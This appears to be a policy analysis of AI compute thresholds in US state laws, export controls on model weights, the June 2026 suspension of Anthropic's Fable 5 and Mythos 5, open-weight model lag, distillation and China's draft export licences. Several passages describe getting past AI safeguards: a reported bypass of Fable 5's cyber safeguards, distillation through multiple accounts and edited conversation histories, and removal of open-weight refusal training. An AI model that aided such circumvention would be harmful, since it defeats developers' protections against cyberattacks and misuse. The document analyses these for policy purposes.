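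The third developer is a foreign company that posts its weights online. Crowell & Moring reads the laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states. The definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so publishing weights counts. But current Chinese models appear to have been trained with too little compute to qualify. The largest Chinese training runs of 2026 used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the 10^26 threshold. Kimi K3 would reach that threshold only after training on about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Kimi K3 performs strongly and may be above the European threshold, but it is very unlikely to be a frontier model under the American laws.

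If a future Chinese model crossed the line, its developer would have legal duties, but a start-up with little revenue would face no penalties for breaching them, and a state would struggle to collect penalties from a larger company without American assets. An American company that downloaded and fine-tuned the model would probably not take on the developer's duties, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to cross the line, and fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of that.

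When covered companies assess catastrophic risk, they can disregard information that is publicly available in substantially similar form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model". A large American developer therefore cannot discount a danger just because people can get the same instructions from a downloaded open-weight Chinese model.

### Why a fixed line covers less capability over time

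Suppose that improvements in algorithms let developers get g times as much from each operation every year. A capability that once took 10^26 FLOP will take 10^26 ÷ g^t after t years. It will take only 10^25 once g^t equals 10, which happens after

t = ln 10 ÷ ln g

If efficiency rises threefold a year, this takes about 2.1 years. At sixfold, it takes about 1.3.

In 2024, Kembery cited an estimate that required compute halves about every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.9-fold to 4.8-fold.

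| Efficiency gain per year | Years until 10^25 FLOP achieves what took 10^26 |
|---|---:|
| 1.9 times (low end of the interval) | 3.6 |
| 2.7 times (central estimate) | 2.3 |
| 3 times | 2.1 |
| 4.8 times (high end of the interval) | 1.5 |
| 6 times | 1.3 |

A sixfold gain is outside this interval, but the estimate predates the reasoning models that appeared from late 2024, so progress may have sped up since then. Moonshot claims that K3's design scales 2.5 times as efficiently as that of K2, released a year earlier, which would fit the central estimate. But this is a company's claim about its own product, and it covers only changes in architecture.

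In a more dramatic example, Ball says GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had 1.8 trillion parameters, and that models with 8 billion matched the original version on key benchmarks 18 months later. The comparison exaggerates the fall in training compute, because developers train small models on much more text per parameter. The small models may also be worse than GPT-4 at tasks those benchmarks don't measure.

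Even at rates of progress in the middle of the range, a company that stayed below the state laws' line by keeping its runs at 2 × 10^25 operations could soon match what 10^26 achieved in 2026. This would take about 18 months at threefold progress a year, or 11 months at sixfold.

Leading developers keep training larger models. Crowell & Moring cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The laws will then cover many more models than they do now, including some well behind the leaders. Models below the line will also be able to do things that only the largest models can do today.

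### Reasoning training and computing power at the time of use

When the European Union drafted its AI Act, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, took 90 to 99 percent of training compute. Developers now add reasoning training. The model attempts many problems, often ones with answers a program can check, and training strengthens the patterns that led to correct answers. A 2025 Epoch AI essay, written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, examined how this change affects compute thresholds.

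The essay compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that Epoch AI believes OpenAI built on it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and o1 scored 77 percent. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, the scores were 50 and 95 percent. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used for GPT-4o's first stage of training, although OpenAI has not published the figures. Some of the gain also came from letting o1 reason for longer before it answered.

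DeepSeek reported that its R1-Zero model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent after 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that this took a fifth as much compute as the first stage of training. Adding a fifth to V3's 3.3 × 10^24 operations gives about 4 × 10^24, or 4 percent of the state threshold.

The state laws count reinforcement learning, but they give one operation of reasoning training the same weight as one operation of text-prediction training. This problem may matter less as reasoning training grows. Epoch AI found that the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. If it started at a tenth of the compute used for text prediction, one such increase would make the two equal. After that, reasoning training could grow only about as fast as the developer's total supply of chips, and it would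 add heavily to the total counted under the laws.

Other work may not count toward the total. Developers use existing models to write training text and train separate models to grade answers, and none of the three state laws expressly mentions either practice. Epoch AI estimates that generating text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25 percent as much compute as pre-training the model.

Computing power used after training is a larger gap. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that no existing threshold regime attached duties to it. In the paper's example, a capability that takes 10^26 operations of training when the model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 when the model can reason at length or try repeatedly.

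Suppose that a model solves a certain problem in 5 percent of attempts, that the attempts are independent, and that the user can recognise a correct solution. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4 percent

V3 has 37 billion active parameters. At two operations per parameter for each token and 10,000 tokens per attempt, the 100 attempts would take about 7 × 10^16 operations. That is less than a billionth of the state threshold, and a single H100 running at 40 percent of its rated speed could do it in about three minutes. Memory limits would make this slower in practice, but it would still take little computing time. Making many attempts fails when the answers are hard to check, as with a laboratory procedure that takes weeks to test.

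Tools can also make a finished model more capable. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's o3 does markedly better with tools, without more training. Someone who downloads open weights can give the model tools and let it attempt a task repeatedly without telling the developer, so even an accurate figure for training compute may be a poor guide to what that person can do with the model.

### A first filter or a measure of danger

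Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, thinks compute thresholds are shortsighted. In Ansari's summary of her argument, more training compute does not reliably mean more risk, and the relationship changes over time. Ball objects that regulators cannot settle on a good number. As compute becomes cheaper, they have to raise the threshold to spare small companies, but as developers become more efficient, a higher threshold misses more capable models. He considered SB 1047 outdated before it could become law because it probably would not have covered OpenAI's first reasoning models.

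Ball also worried that developers could train a model across several data centres to hide the size of the run. Splitting the run would not change a developer's duties under the state laws, which count the whole run wherever it takes place. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* says it is hard to imagine a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then brazenly lying to the government about it. This is a reasonable answer for an American company with a lot to lose, but a weaker one for a foreign developer that doesn't expect any state to enforce the duty.

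Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that compute is a crude proxy, and Heim and Koessler want to use it only as a first filter. Pistillo and Villalobos defend thresholds but identify four ways around them: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and running a model with unusually large amounts of compute. Ansari says that Pistillo and other co-authors accept that thresholds need to be combined with capability tests and monitoring after release.

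Hooker and Heim therefore disagree less about how well compute measures danger than about whether a filter that misses some models is worth having. Transformer supports such a filter because testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would be expensive, and small companies would bear much of the cost for models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. A filter based on compute puts the cost on companies that can afford it. The filter works only if new dangers appear first in models above the line.

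Pilz, Heim and Brown give a reason to expect this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Rising efficiency lets more developers reach any given level of performance (the "access effect"), and it lets each developer achieve more with the compute it has (the "performance effect"). Suppose a leader can use 10^27 operations and a follower 10^25. If efficiency triples each year, the follower needs about 4.2 years to reach the leader's original level, but the leader is still ahead because it has gained from the same progress. New capabilities therefore tend to appear first among the developers with the most compute, even as older ones spread.

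If that is right, duties on the leaders can give everyone else advance warning of what is coming. The warning period is probably shorter than efficiency gains alone would suggest. If efficiency tripled every year, it would take about 18 months to make up a fivefold difference in compute, such as the one between 10^26 operations and the largest Chinese runs. Yet the best Chinese models were only about six months behind. Faster efficiency gains, learning from American models' outputs, or better performance on benchmarks than in real use could explain some of the difference.

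The argument also does not show that the spread of older capabilities is harmless. Pilz, Heim and Brown accept this and want governments to use the delay to prepare defences. The state laws give officials information that could help with this, but they do not require anyone to prepare.

### Moving the line, testing models or regulating companies

From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. The department must prefer tests that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Only the legislature can change the definitions. New York's regulator will include recommended updates in annual reports from 2028, and Illinois's from 2029.

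Deciding which way to move the threshold is harder. If California wanted to keep covering the capabilities that 10^26 operations could produce in January 2026, and efficiency rose threefold a year, it would have to lower the threshold to about 1.1 × 10^25 by January 2028. That is close to the European figure and would cover many companies far behind the leaders. If California wanted to cover only the leaders, it would have to raise the threshold as they trained larger models. SB 1047's cost test would have done this automatically, because $100 million buys more operations as prices fall. A rising threshold suits a law meant to give early warning of new capabilities, but it does not help track existing ones as they spread.

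Capability tests would address Newsom's question about actual risks more directly. Some versions of SB 1047 covered models with capabilities similar to those of a model at the compute threshold, and such a clause could reach an efficient model like K3. But a developer would not know whether the law applied until it had trained and tested the model, and the result could depend on which tools the testers gave the model and how many attempts they allowed. Testing an open-weight model would be of little use after publication, and testing it before publication requires the developer's cooperation.

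A regulator can also set duties by company, covering all of a developer's work, without deciding exactly which operations count towards each model. Epoch AI suggests this as one way to avoid disputes over how to define compute. The $500 million revenue test is a partial step in this direction, but it applies only to companies that have crossed the compute line. Revenue is also a poor measure of who is building advanced AI, because it leaves out a well-funded start-up with little revenue and would include a profitable company with a mediocre model.

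Spending on AI development would be a better test for the start-up. New York's original limit of $100 million in total training compute came close to a spending test, although it too applied only to developers of frontier models. A spending test would work less well for foreign developers. At the 2024 rental price, a run of 2 × 10^25 operations cost about $20 million, so a Chinese company could complete several before reaching the limit, and New York would have trouble checking its accounts. Rules that apply to companies also don't cover copies of a model that other people already have.

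For American companies, the best available design probably combines a spending test with a clause covering models that match the leaders' capabilities. This would cover the start-up and make it harder for developers to avoid duties just by becoming more efficient. A foreign company that publishes its model weights and has nothing to lose in the United States would remain almost as free as it is now.

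### Whether Congress will override the states

Congress could replace the state laws before any of these changes happen. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order doesn't repeal those laws.

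The administration has also pressured legislators directly. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, proposed a bill that used the same 10^26 line and put its heaviest duties on companies earning at least $500 million. The White House told the state's Senate leader in February 2026 that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the state Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. Fiefia plans to try again.

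The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. It covers only developers who train models using more than 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would have barred states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That wording refers to AI developers in general, and if courts had read it that way, a company below the line could have escaped both the federal duties and any new state duties in these areas.

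On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would leave more protective state laws in force. That would let Illinois keep its audits and might let a state lower its compute threshold or add a capability test. The full text was not public at the end of November, so it was unclear who would decide whether a state law was more protective.

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December, when Keith (2026) reported on the dispute over federal preemption in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before then. New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's take effect on 1 January.

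## Limits on access to closed models when open-weight models follow

Laws in California, New York and Illinois regulate how developers manage the risks of their largest models, but mostly let developers choose their customers. The federal government has twice tried to limit access directly. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 restricted where companies could send the weights of closed models, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models. Such limits are most useful while no open-weight model has the same capabilities, because people who can download an equivalent have little need for the closed model.

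### A control tied to the best open model

The AI Diffusion Rule, best known for sorting countries into three groups for chip sales, also covered models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. Companies from 18 friendly countries could qualify for an exception if they met security conditions. For most others, the bureau would refuse a licence by default. It reasoned that a terrorist group that obtained the weights even once could keep the model's full capabilities permanently.

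The rule did not restrict the use of models over the internet. A company in Brazil could still send questions to the most advanced American models while the weights stayed on the developer's servers. The bureau wanted foreign customers to benefit from these models without holding copies that could leak.

Open-weight models needed no licence at any size. The bureau knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations and considered the best of them weaker than the best closed models. It also judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks "for now".

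The rule extended this exemption to closed models less powerful than the most powerful published model, because an adversary has no reason to steal a closed model if it can download a better one. The government's AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department would make the comparison. *The Parting Blow*, an analysis by the American law firm ArentFox Schiff, points out that this let the threshold rise as developers published stronger models.

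If the best open-weight model performed as well as a typical closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would rise to that figure, and closed models below it would no longer need a licence. If open models trailed by six months, each closed model would be controlled for about six months. A Chinese company could therefore loosen American controls on American weights by releasing an open-weight model better than the existing ones.

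The exemption was worded less clearly than the idea behind it. It covered models trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 probably took far fewer than 10^26 operations, so if officials had counted what Moonshot itself needed, the exemption would have applied to no one, not even developers of closed models weaker than K3. The bureau's explanation suggests that it meant to compare the models' capabilities, but officials never had to decide.

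The rule also applied to closed models that foreign developers trained on chips made with American technology. A foreign developer could avoid the licence requirement by publishing the model's weights, which spreads the model more widely than selling it would.

Companies were to comply with the AI Diffusion rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule and would issue a replacement, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025). The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that no official document had removed the rule's text, although people often call the 2025 announcement a rescission. The controls on weights were still in the federal code, and the department was still promising a rule to formally rescind them.

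### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in early June 2026. Fable 5 was generally available and had safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 was available only to selected organisations.

On 12 June, the US government told Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that this included its own foreign employees. The company disabled both models for all customers, presumably because it could not quickly tell which of them were foreign. The order went much further than the Diffusion Rule, which had not restricted use over the internet.

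The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the demonstration it reviewed found only minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic had an interest in minimizing the concern, but the government published no evidence for its view. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

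On 16 June, four days into the suspension, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model yet published, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. Anthropic's foreign employees could download it even though they could not use Fable 5.

Access to Anthropic's models returned in stages. According to Mayer Brown (2026), a second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a third letter, dated 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models after 18 days. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, but Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions later that month. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights ten days later.

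The government could reverse the order because the weights had never left Anthropic's control, but it could not have done the same with GLM-5.2. The additional safeguards on Fable 5 may be a lasting gain, although nobody has shown how much they reduced the risk. But American companies and security teams lost access to the models along with everyone else.

The order also gave foreign customers a reason to prefer open weights, since a company running GLM-5.2 on its own servers doesn't have to worry that Washington will cut off its access overnight. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that if Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would harm American AI companies as well as the economies building on their products.

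### How far behind the open models were

The order would have been largely pointless if GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 could do what Anthropic's models could. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests them for the British government, have measured the difference in capability.

CAISI borrows a method from school examinations, treating models as pupils and tasks as questions. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the larger version of DeepSeek's V4, CAISI (2026) assumed that the probability of a model solving a task is

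p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

where θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. A computer program finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of many models on many tasks. CAISI then looks for the date at which American models reached the same θ as the Chinese model. The lag is the time between that date and the Chinese model's release.

CAISI converts θ into a score on which 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by

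10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro performed most like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

GLM-5.2 was closer to the leading models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and its cyber capabilities to those of Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

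AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only cyber capabilities. It puts GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models, whereas the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that AISI used 70 narrow tasks as well as simulated attacks in which a model has to combine many skills. The open models were further behind on one of these simulations, The Last Ones, than on the narrow tasks. It simulates an attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

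| Open-weight model | Evaluator and test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subject areas | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 | About 5 to 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all areas | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
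| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

In their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes found K3 better than GLM-5.2 and well below the leading American models, but did not estimate its lag in months. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading models. In another test, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never gained the most serious kind of control, the ability to run any code it chose, while the leading models did so in 20 cases on average.

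The open-weight models released after the June order were therefore weaker than the best closed models, at least for cyberattacks, so the order withheld capabilities that people could not yet get by downloading a model. But if the lag of four to seven months reported by AISI held, open-weight models would match the closed models of June 2026 between October 2026 and January 2027. Even a permanent ban on foreign access would then have denied foreigners these capabilities for only about half a year.

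A shorter lag in months does not necessarily mean a smaller gap in capability. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz guesses that K3 is about six months behind but adds that "the months are denser now". If closed models improve twice as fast as before, a four-month lag represents the same capability gap that an eight-month lag used to.

### Why leaderboards show a smaller gap

In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro matched models released about two months earlier, whereas CAISI put the lag at about eight months. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on one test, the GPQA Diamond science questions. The difference in lag seems to come mainly from which tests each side used.

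CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, while a developer can choose which ones to report. Two of CAISI's tests also used tasks that were not public. PortBench asks a model to rewrite a program in another language, and part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, is available only to a few outsiders. The scores, in percent, show how much the choice matters:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
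|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPQA Diamond, public science questions | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, public software problems | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench, unpublished software problems | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2, partly private puzzles | 46 | 63 | 79 |

On the public tests shown here, V4 Pro was within seven points of GPT-5.5, but on the two non-public tests it was more than 30 points behind. Public questions and answers may end up in training data, or developers may tune their models to familiar tasks. The public tests may also be easier, and when every model scores above 90 percent, even a large difference in ability can only appear as a few points. Whether a test is public can't fully explain the results, because V4 Pro also did badly on a difficult set of public hacking challenges, where CAISI estimated its score at 32 percent, compared with 71 percent for GPT-5.5.

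Z.ai's claims for GLM-5.2 had the same problem. The company said the model ranked between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but it scored 42 percent on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6.

Leaderboards can also hide how many tokens a model needs to produce its answers. Mowshowitz points out that Moonshot reported K3's scores at its maximum effort setting, which typically uses far more tokens than Fable or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol use in similar tests. He expects K3 to be less impressive in practice. Most leaderboards consist of short tasks, while AISI found the largest gap on long ones.

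K3's first place on a coding leaderboard is still useful information for the many customers who want help with the kind of task the leaderboard measures. But a government deciding whether to restrict a closed model because of cyberattacks should pay more attention to the cyber tests.

### What distillation adds

The Diffusion Rule allowed foreigners to use closed models as long as they didn't get the weights. Distillation weakens the distinction between using a model and having its weights, because a developer can train another model on the closed model's answers.

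The developer sends the stronger model many questions, often through multiple accounts, and saves the answers. It discards the bad ones and trains its own model to produce the rest. Answers that include the stronger model's reasoning are especially useful because they also show how to work through the problem. The developer never sees the stronger model's weights, and its own model does not become a copy of the original.

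Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, according to The Business Times. Anthropic attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reports that earlier in the year Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of a similar campaign, and that OpenAI told American lawmakers DeepSeek was targeting its models. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance.

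Some arithmetic helps to show what 200 million exchanges could contribute. If each produced 2,000 useful tokens, the total would be

2 × 10^8 × 2,000 = 4 × 10^11 tokens

That is less than 3 percent of the text on which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, and several developers would have shared it. Training a model of K3's size on all of it would take about

6 × (1.04 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^11) ≈ 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP

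or roughly 1 percent of one of the largest Chinese training runs. Distillation therefore cannot replace the first stage of training. It can supply good examples for the later stage, and the cost in computing power is so small that compute thresholds would hardly register it.

This fits Mowshowitz's assessment of K3, which he considers "somewhat distilled" and closer to the American leaders in the later stage of training than in the first. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain the model's weakness at cyberattacks. A plausible reason is that Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards block many requests for help with cyberattacks, leaving fewer examples to learn from.

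The dates limit what K3 could have learned from Fable 5, the model that the White House accused Moonshot of distilling. Fable 5 was publicly available for a few days in June and about two weeks in July before Moonshot announced K3. That could have been enough time for some late refinement, but not for Fable 5 to shape most of K3's training. Moonshot could have drawn on older American models for much longer.

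*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes several changes Anthropic has since made to make distillation harder. Users can no longer edit a conversation's history to draw out the model's reasoning, and older models cannot read the reasoning of newer ones. A detection system looks for bulk extraction, and Anthropic charges for some malicious requests even when they return nothing useful. The company claims that these measures reduce extractable reasoning by 90 to 99 percent, and that its detection system wrongly flags fewer than one case in a thousand. It also admits that the measures cost it revenue and can inconvenience legitimate users.

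These measures will provide better evidence about distillation than the accusations. If Chinese developers depended heavily on outputs from American models, their next models should fall further behind, unless the developers find another source. Anonymous accounts of delays at Z.ai and Moonshot suggest such dependence, but Moonshot has reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models instead. Anthropic had asked other companies to adopt similar defences because it expected distillation to move to the least protected service.

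### Misuse of open weights

Developers of closed models can refuse requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. With open weights, the developer can only train the model to refuse, and users can undo that training. CAISI therefore treats its results on refusals as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

Even without such changes, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but refused none of ten tasks that involved developing an attack step by step. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the British and American tests.

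Tests of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones may understate how useful the open-weight models are to criminals. The evaluators switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. A criminal who buys ordinary access to Fable 5 gets a model with those safeguards on, and may do better with a weaker model that never refuses.

K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10 percent and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tried 22 times would have about a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once:

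1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90

A real network would be harder to attack than the simulation, which has no defenders, no penalty for noisy attempts and a route its designers deliberately included. The institutes conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

Hardware is another obstacle for criminals. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each its weights take up 2.8 terabytes, the combined memory of 35 H100s. Most criminals would have to rent that much computing power, which gives hosting companies a chance to notice them. Smaller models don't present this obstacle.

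This evidence is about what people could do with open weights. Reliable figures on what they have done are harder to find, partly because developers have no record of how people use models they run privately. Closed models have caused harm too. The break-ins that led the European Commission to threaten recalls in September involved OpenAI's own agents. So far, the case against open weights rests more on what the models can do and the fact that they can't be recalled than on known damage.

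### What openness is good for

The Bureau of Industry and Security listed several benefits of open weights when it exempted them from the Diffusion Rule. Small research groups can study how models work and develop defences against attacks. Small companies can build products, such as translation software, that large developers lack the expertise or interest to make. Governments can examine a model without its developer's cooperation, as CAISI did when it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers.

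Price matters as well. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. The National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61 percent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers with many models.

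Countries without a leading developer can also build on open weights. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, Rakuten AI 3.0, which the Japanese government partly funded, turned out to be based on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's main national model uses Alibaba's Qwen. These countries depend on Chinese developers for future versions, but neither Beijing nor Washington can switch off the versions they already have.

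### Restricting Chinese models

American officials have discussed several ways to keep Chinese models out, including putting their developers on the Entity List. Reuters reported in June 2026 that in 2025 a government committee had approved adding DeepSeek, but that the administration had held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. By mid-October, the administration had not listed any Chinese developer over distillation, according to Zhou. A listing could make it harder for a developer to get chips, but it would not remove weights the developer had already published.

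Congress has focused on government purchases. The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models. It would also cover software built on those models, so an American company that used Qwen in its product could lose its government customers. A section of the Senate's defence bill would apply a similar ban to the Defense Department. That ban would also cover "derivative models", including those other developers have made from Chinese models by fine-tuning or distillation.

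The ban on derivatives could be hard to enforce. Outsiders discovered the origin of Rakuten's model by reading its configuration files, which a less open developer could change or withhold. For distilled models, even examining the weights may not show which model's outputs were used in training.

How much a ban would help depends on the danger it addresses. If the worry is that sensitive data will reach China, where the model runs matters more than where it was made. Semafor cites the researcher Samm Sacks, who argues that what counts is "who owns and operates" the server. An American company can run a Chinese model on American servers without sending data abroad. A ban makes more sense if officials fear hidden flaws in the model or long-term dependence on Chinese suppliers. It does little against misuse, because criminal groups don't depend on federal contracts.

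### Building open models at home

American companies could instead offer open-weight models good enough for customers to choose them over Chinese ones. Reflection AI, an American startup, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in early October 2026. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them at a time, less than a quarter of the number K3 uses. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI and has a commercial reason to do so, since people who run their own models need chips.

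American open-weight models would reduce dependence on China and give American officials more influence over what developers test before release. But they would not reduce misuse, because people in China or Russia could download them as easily as Americans could, and anyone could remove their safeguards, as with Chinese models. If an American open-weight model were better than every Chinese one, it would also shorten the lag behind closed models and give Chinese developers a new starting point without distillation.

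This approach works best for models some way behind the leaders, because a developer that publishes a model no more capable than those already available adds little new danger and gives customers an alternative. The Diffusion Rule followed the same reasoning when it exempted closed models weaker than the best open one.

### Using the lag to prepare

The remaining option is to accept that dangerous capabilities will spread and to prepare before they do. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. In cybersecurity, companies could use the best closed models to find and fix flaws in their software before open-weight models can find them. The Diffusion Rule was similarly meant to delay the spread of weights, so that people would have time to understand each generation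 of models and develop safeguards.

By AISI's figures, open-weight models now trail closed models in cyber capabilities by four to seven months. AISI warns that a shorter lag leaves defenders less time, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months*. Defenders lose some of that time if they cannot get the closed models. ENISA, for example, waited more than three months for Mythos, which used up roughly half of the lag or more. The June order took Mythos 5 away from American defenders too, until trusted partners received an exemption two weeks later.

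A better access policy would give the closed model to defenders first and to everyone else later. The letter of 26 June was a step towards this, but only for partners that the government trusted. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent legal process "grounded in technical facts". Such a process could set out in advance which capabilities justify a delay, who gets early access and when the restriction ends. Officials could tie the end date to tests of open-weight models, much as the Diffusion Rule tied its threshold to the best published open-weight model.

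Seven months may not be enough time to prepare. A software company may fix a flaw within weeks, but hospitals and small businesses often run old versions for years. Defences against a dangerous pathogen, such as vaccines and better ventilation, can also take much longer than seven months. For those dangers, the buffer is useful mainly as a warning, and a government that wants more time would have to slow the arrival of open-weight models. Most of the leading ones come from China. ChinaTalk reports that the Chinese government proposed export controls on some AI technology in October 2026.

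## China's draft export licences for large open-weight models

Chinese developers publish most of the leading open-weight models, so Beijing may be able to stop the next one before anyone downloads it, which Washington and Brussels hardly can. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export licences for the largest models. One of their tests is a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, the same number as in the American state laws. A strict version would affect many people abroad. In July, an official at China's industry ministry put total downloads of the country's open-source models at more than 10 billion, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026), though that figure doesn't measure the number of users.

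Until October, Beijing had mostly encouraged open releases. On 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that China must "encourage open source". But he also called in that speech for AI to remain secure and controllable, as Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. Webster concluded in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two aims. Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制* (2026) cites reports from July that regulators were discussing tiered export controls on frontier models with the main Chinese AI companies.

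### A draft catalogue and a duty already in force

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of prohibited technologies, which companies may not export, and restricted technologies, which they may export only with a licence. To export a restricted technology, a company normally applies to the provincial commerce department, where officials review the technology before the company signs a contract, and then applies for the licence after signing. Few companies with restricted technology had applied and received permission by mid-2025, according to a law-firm note on Mondaq, *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规* (2025). One reason was that the catalogue's wording made it hard to tell which technologies it covered.

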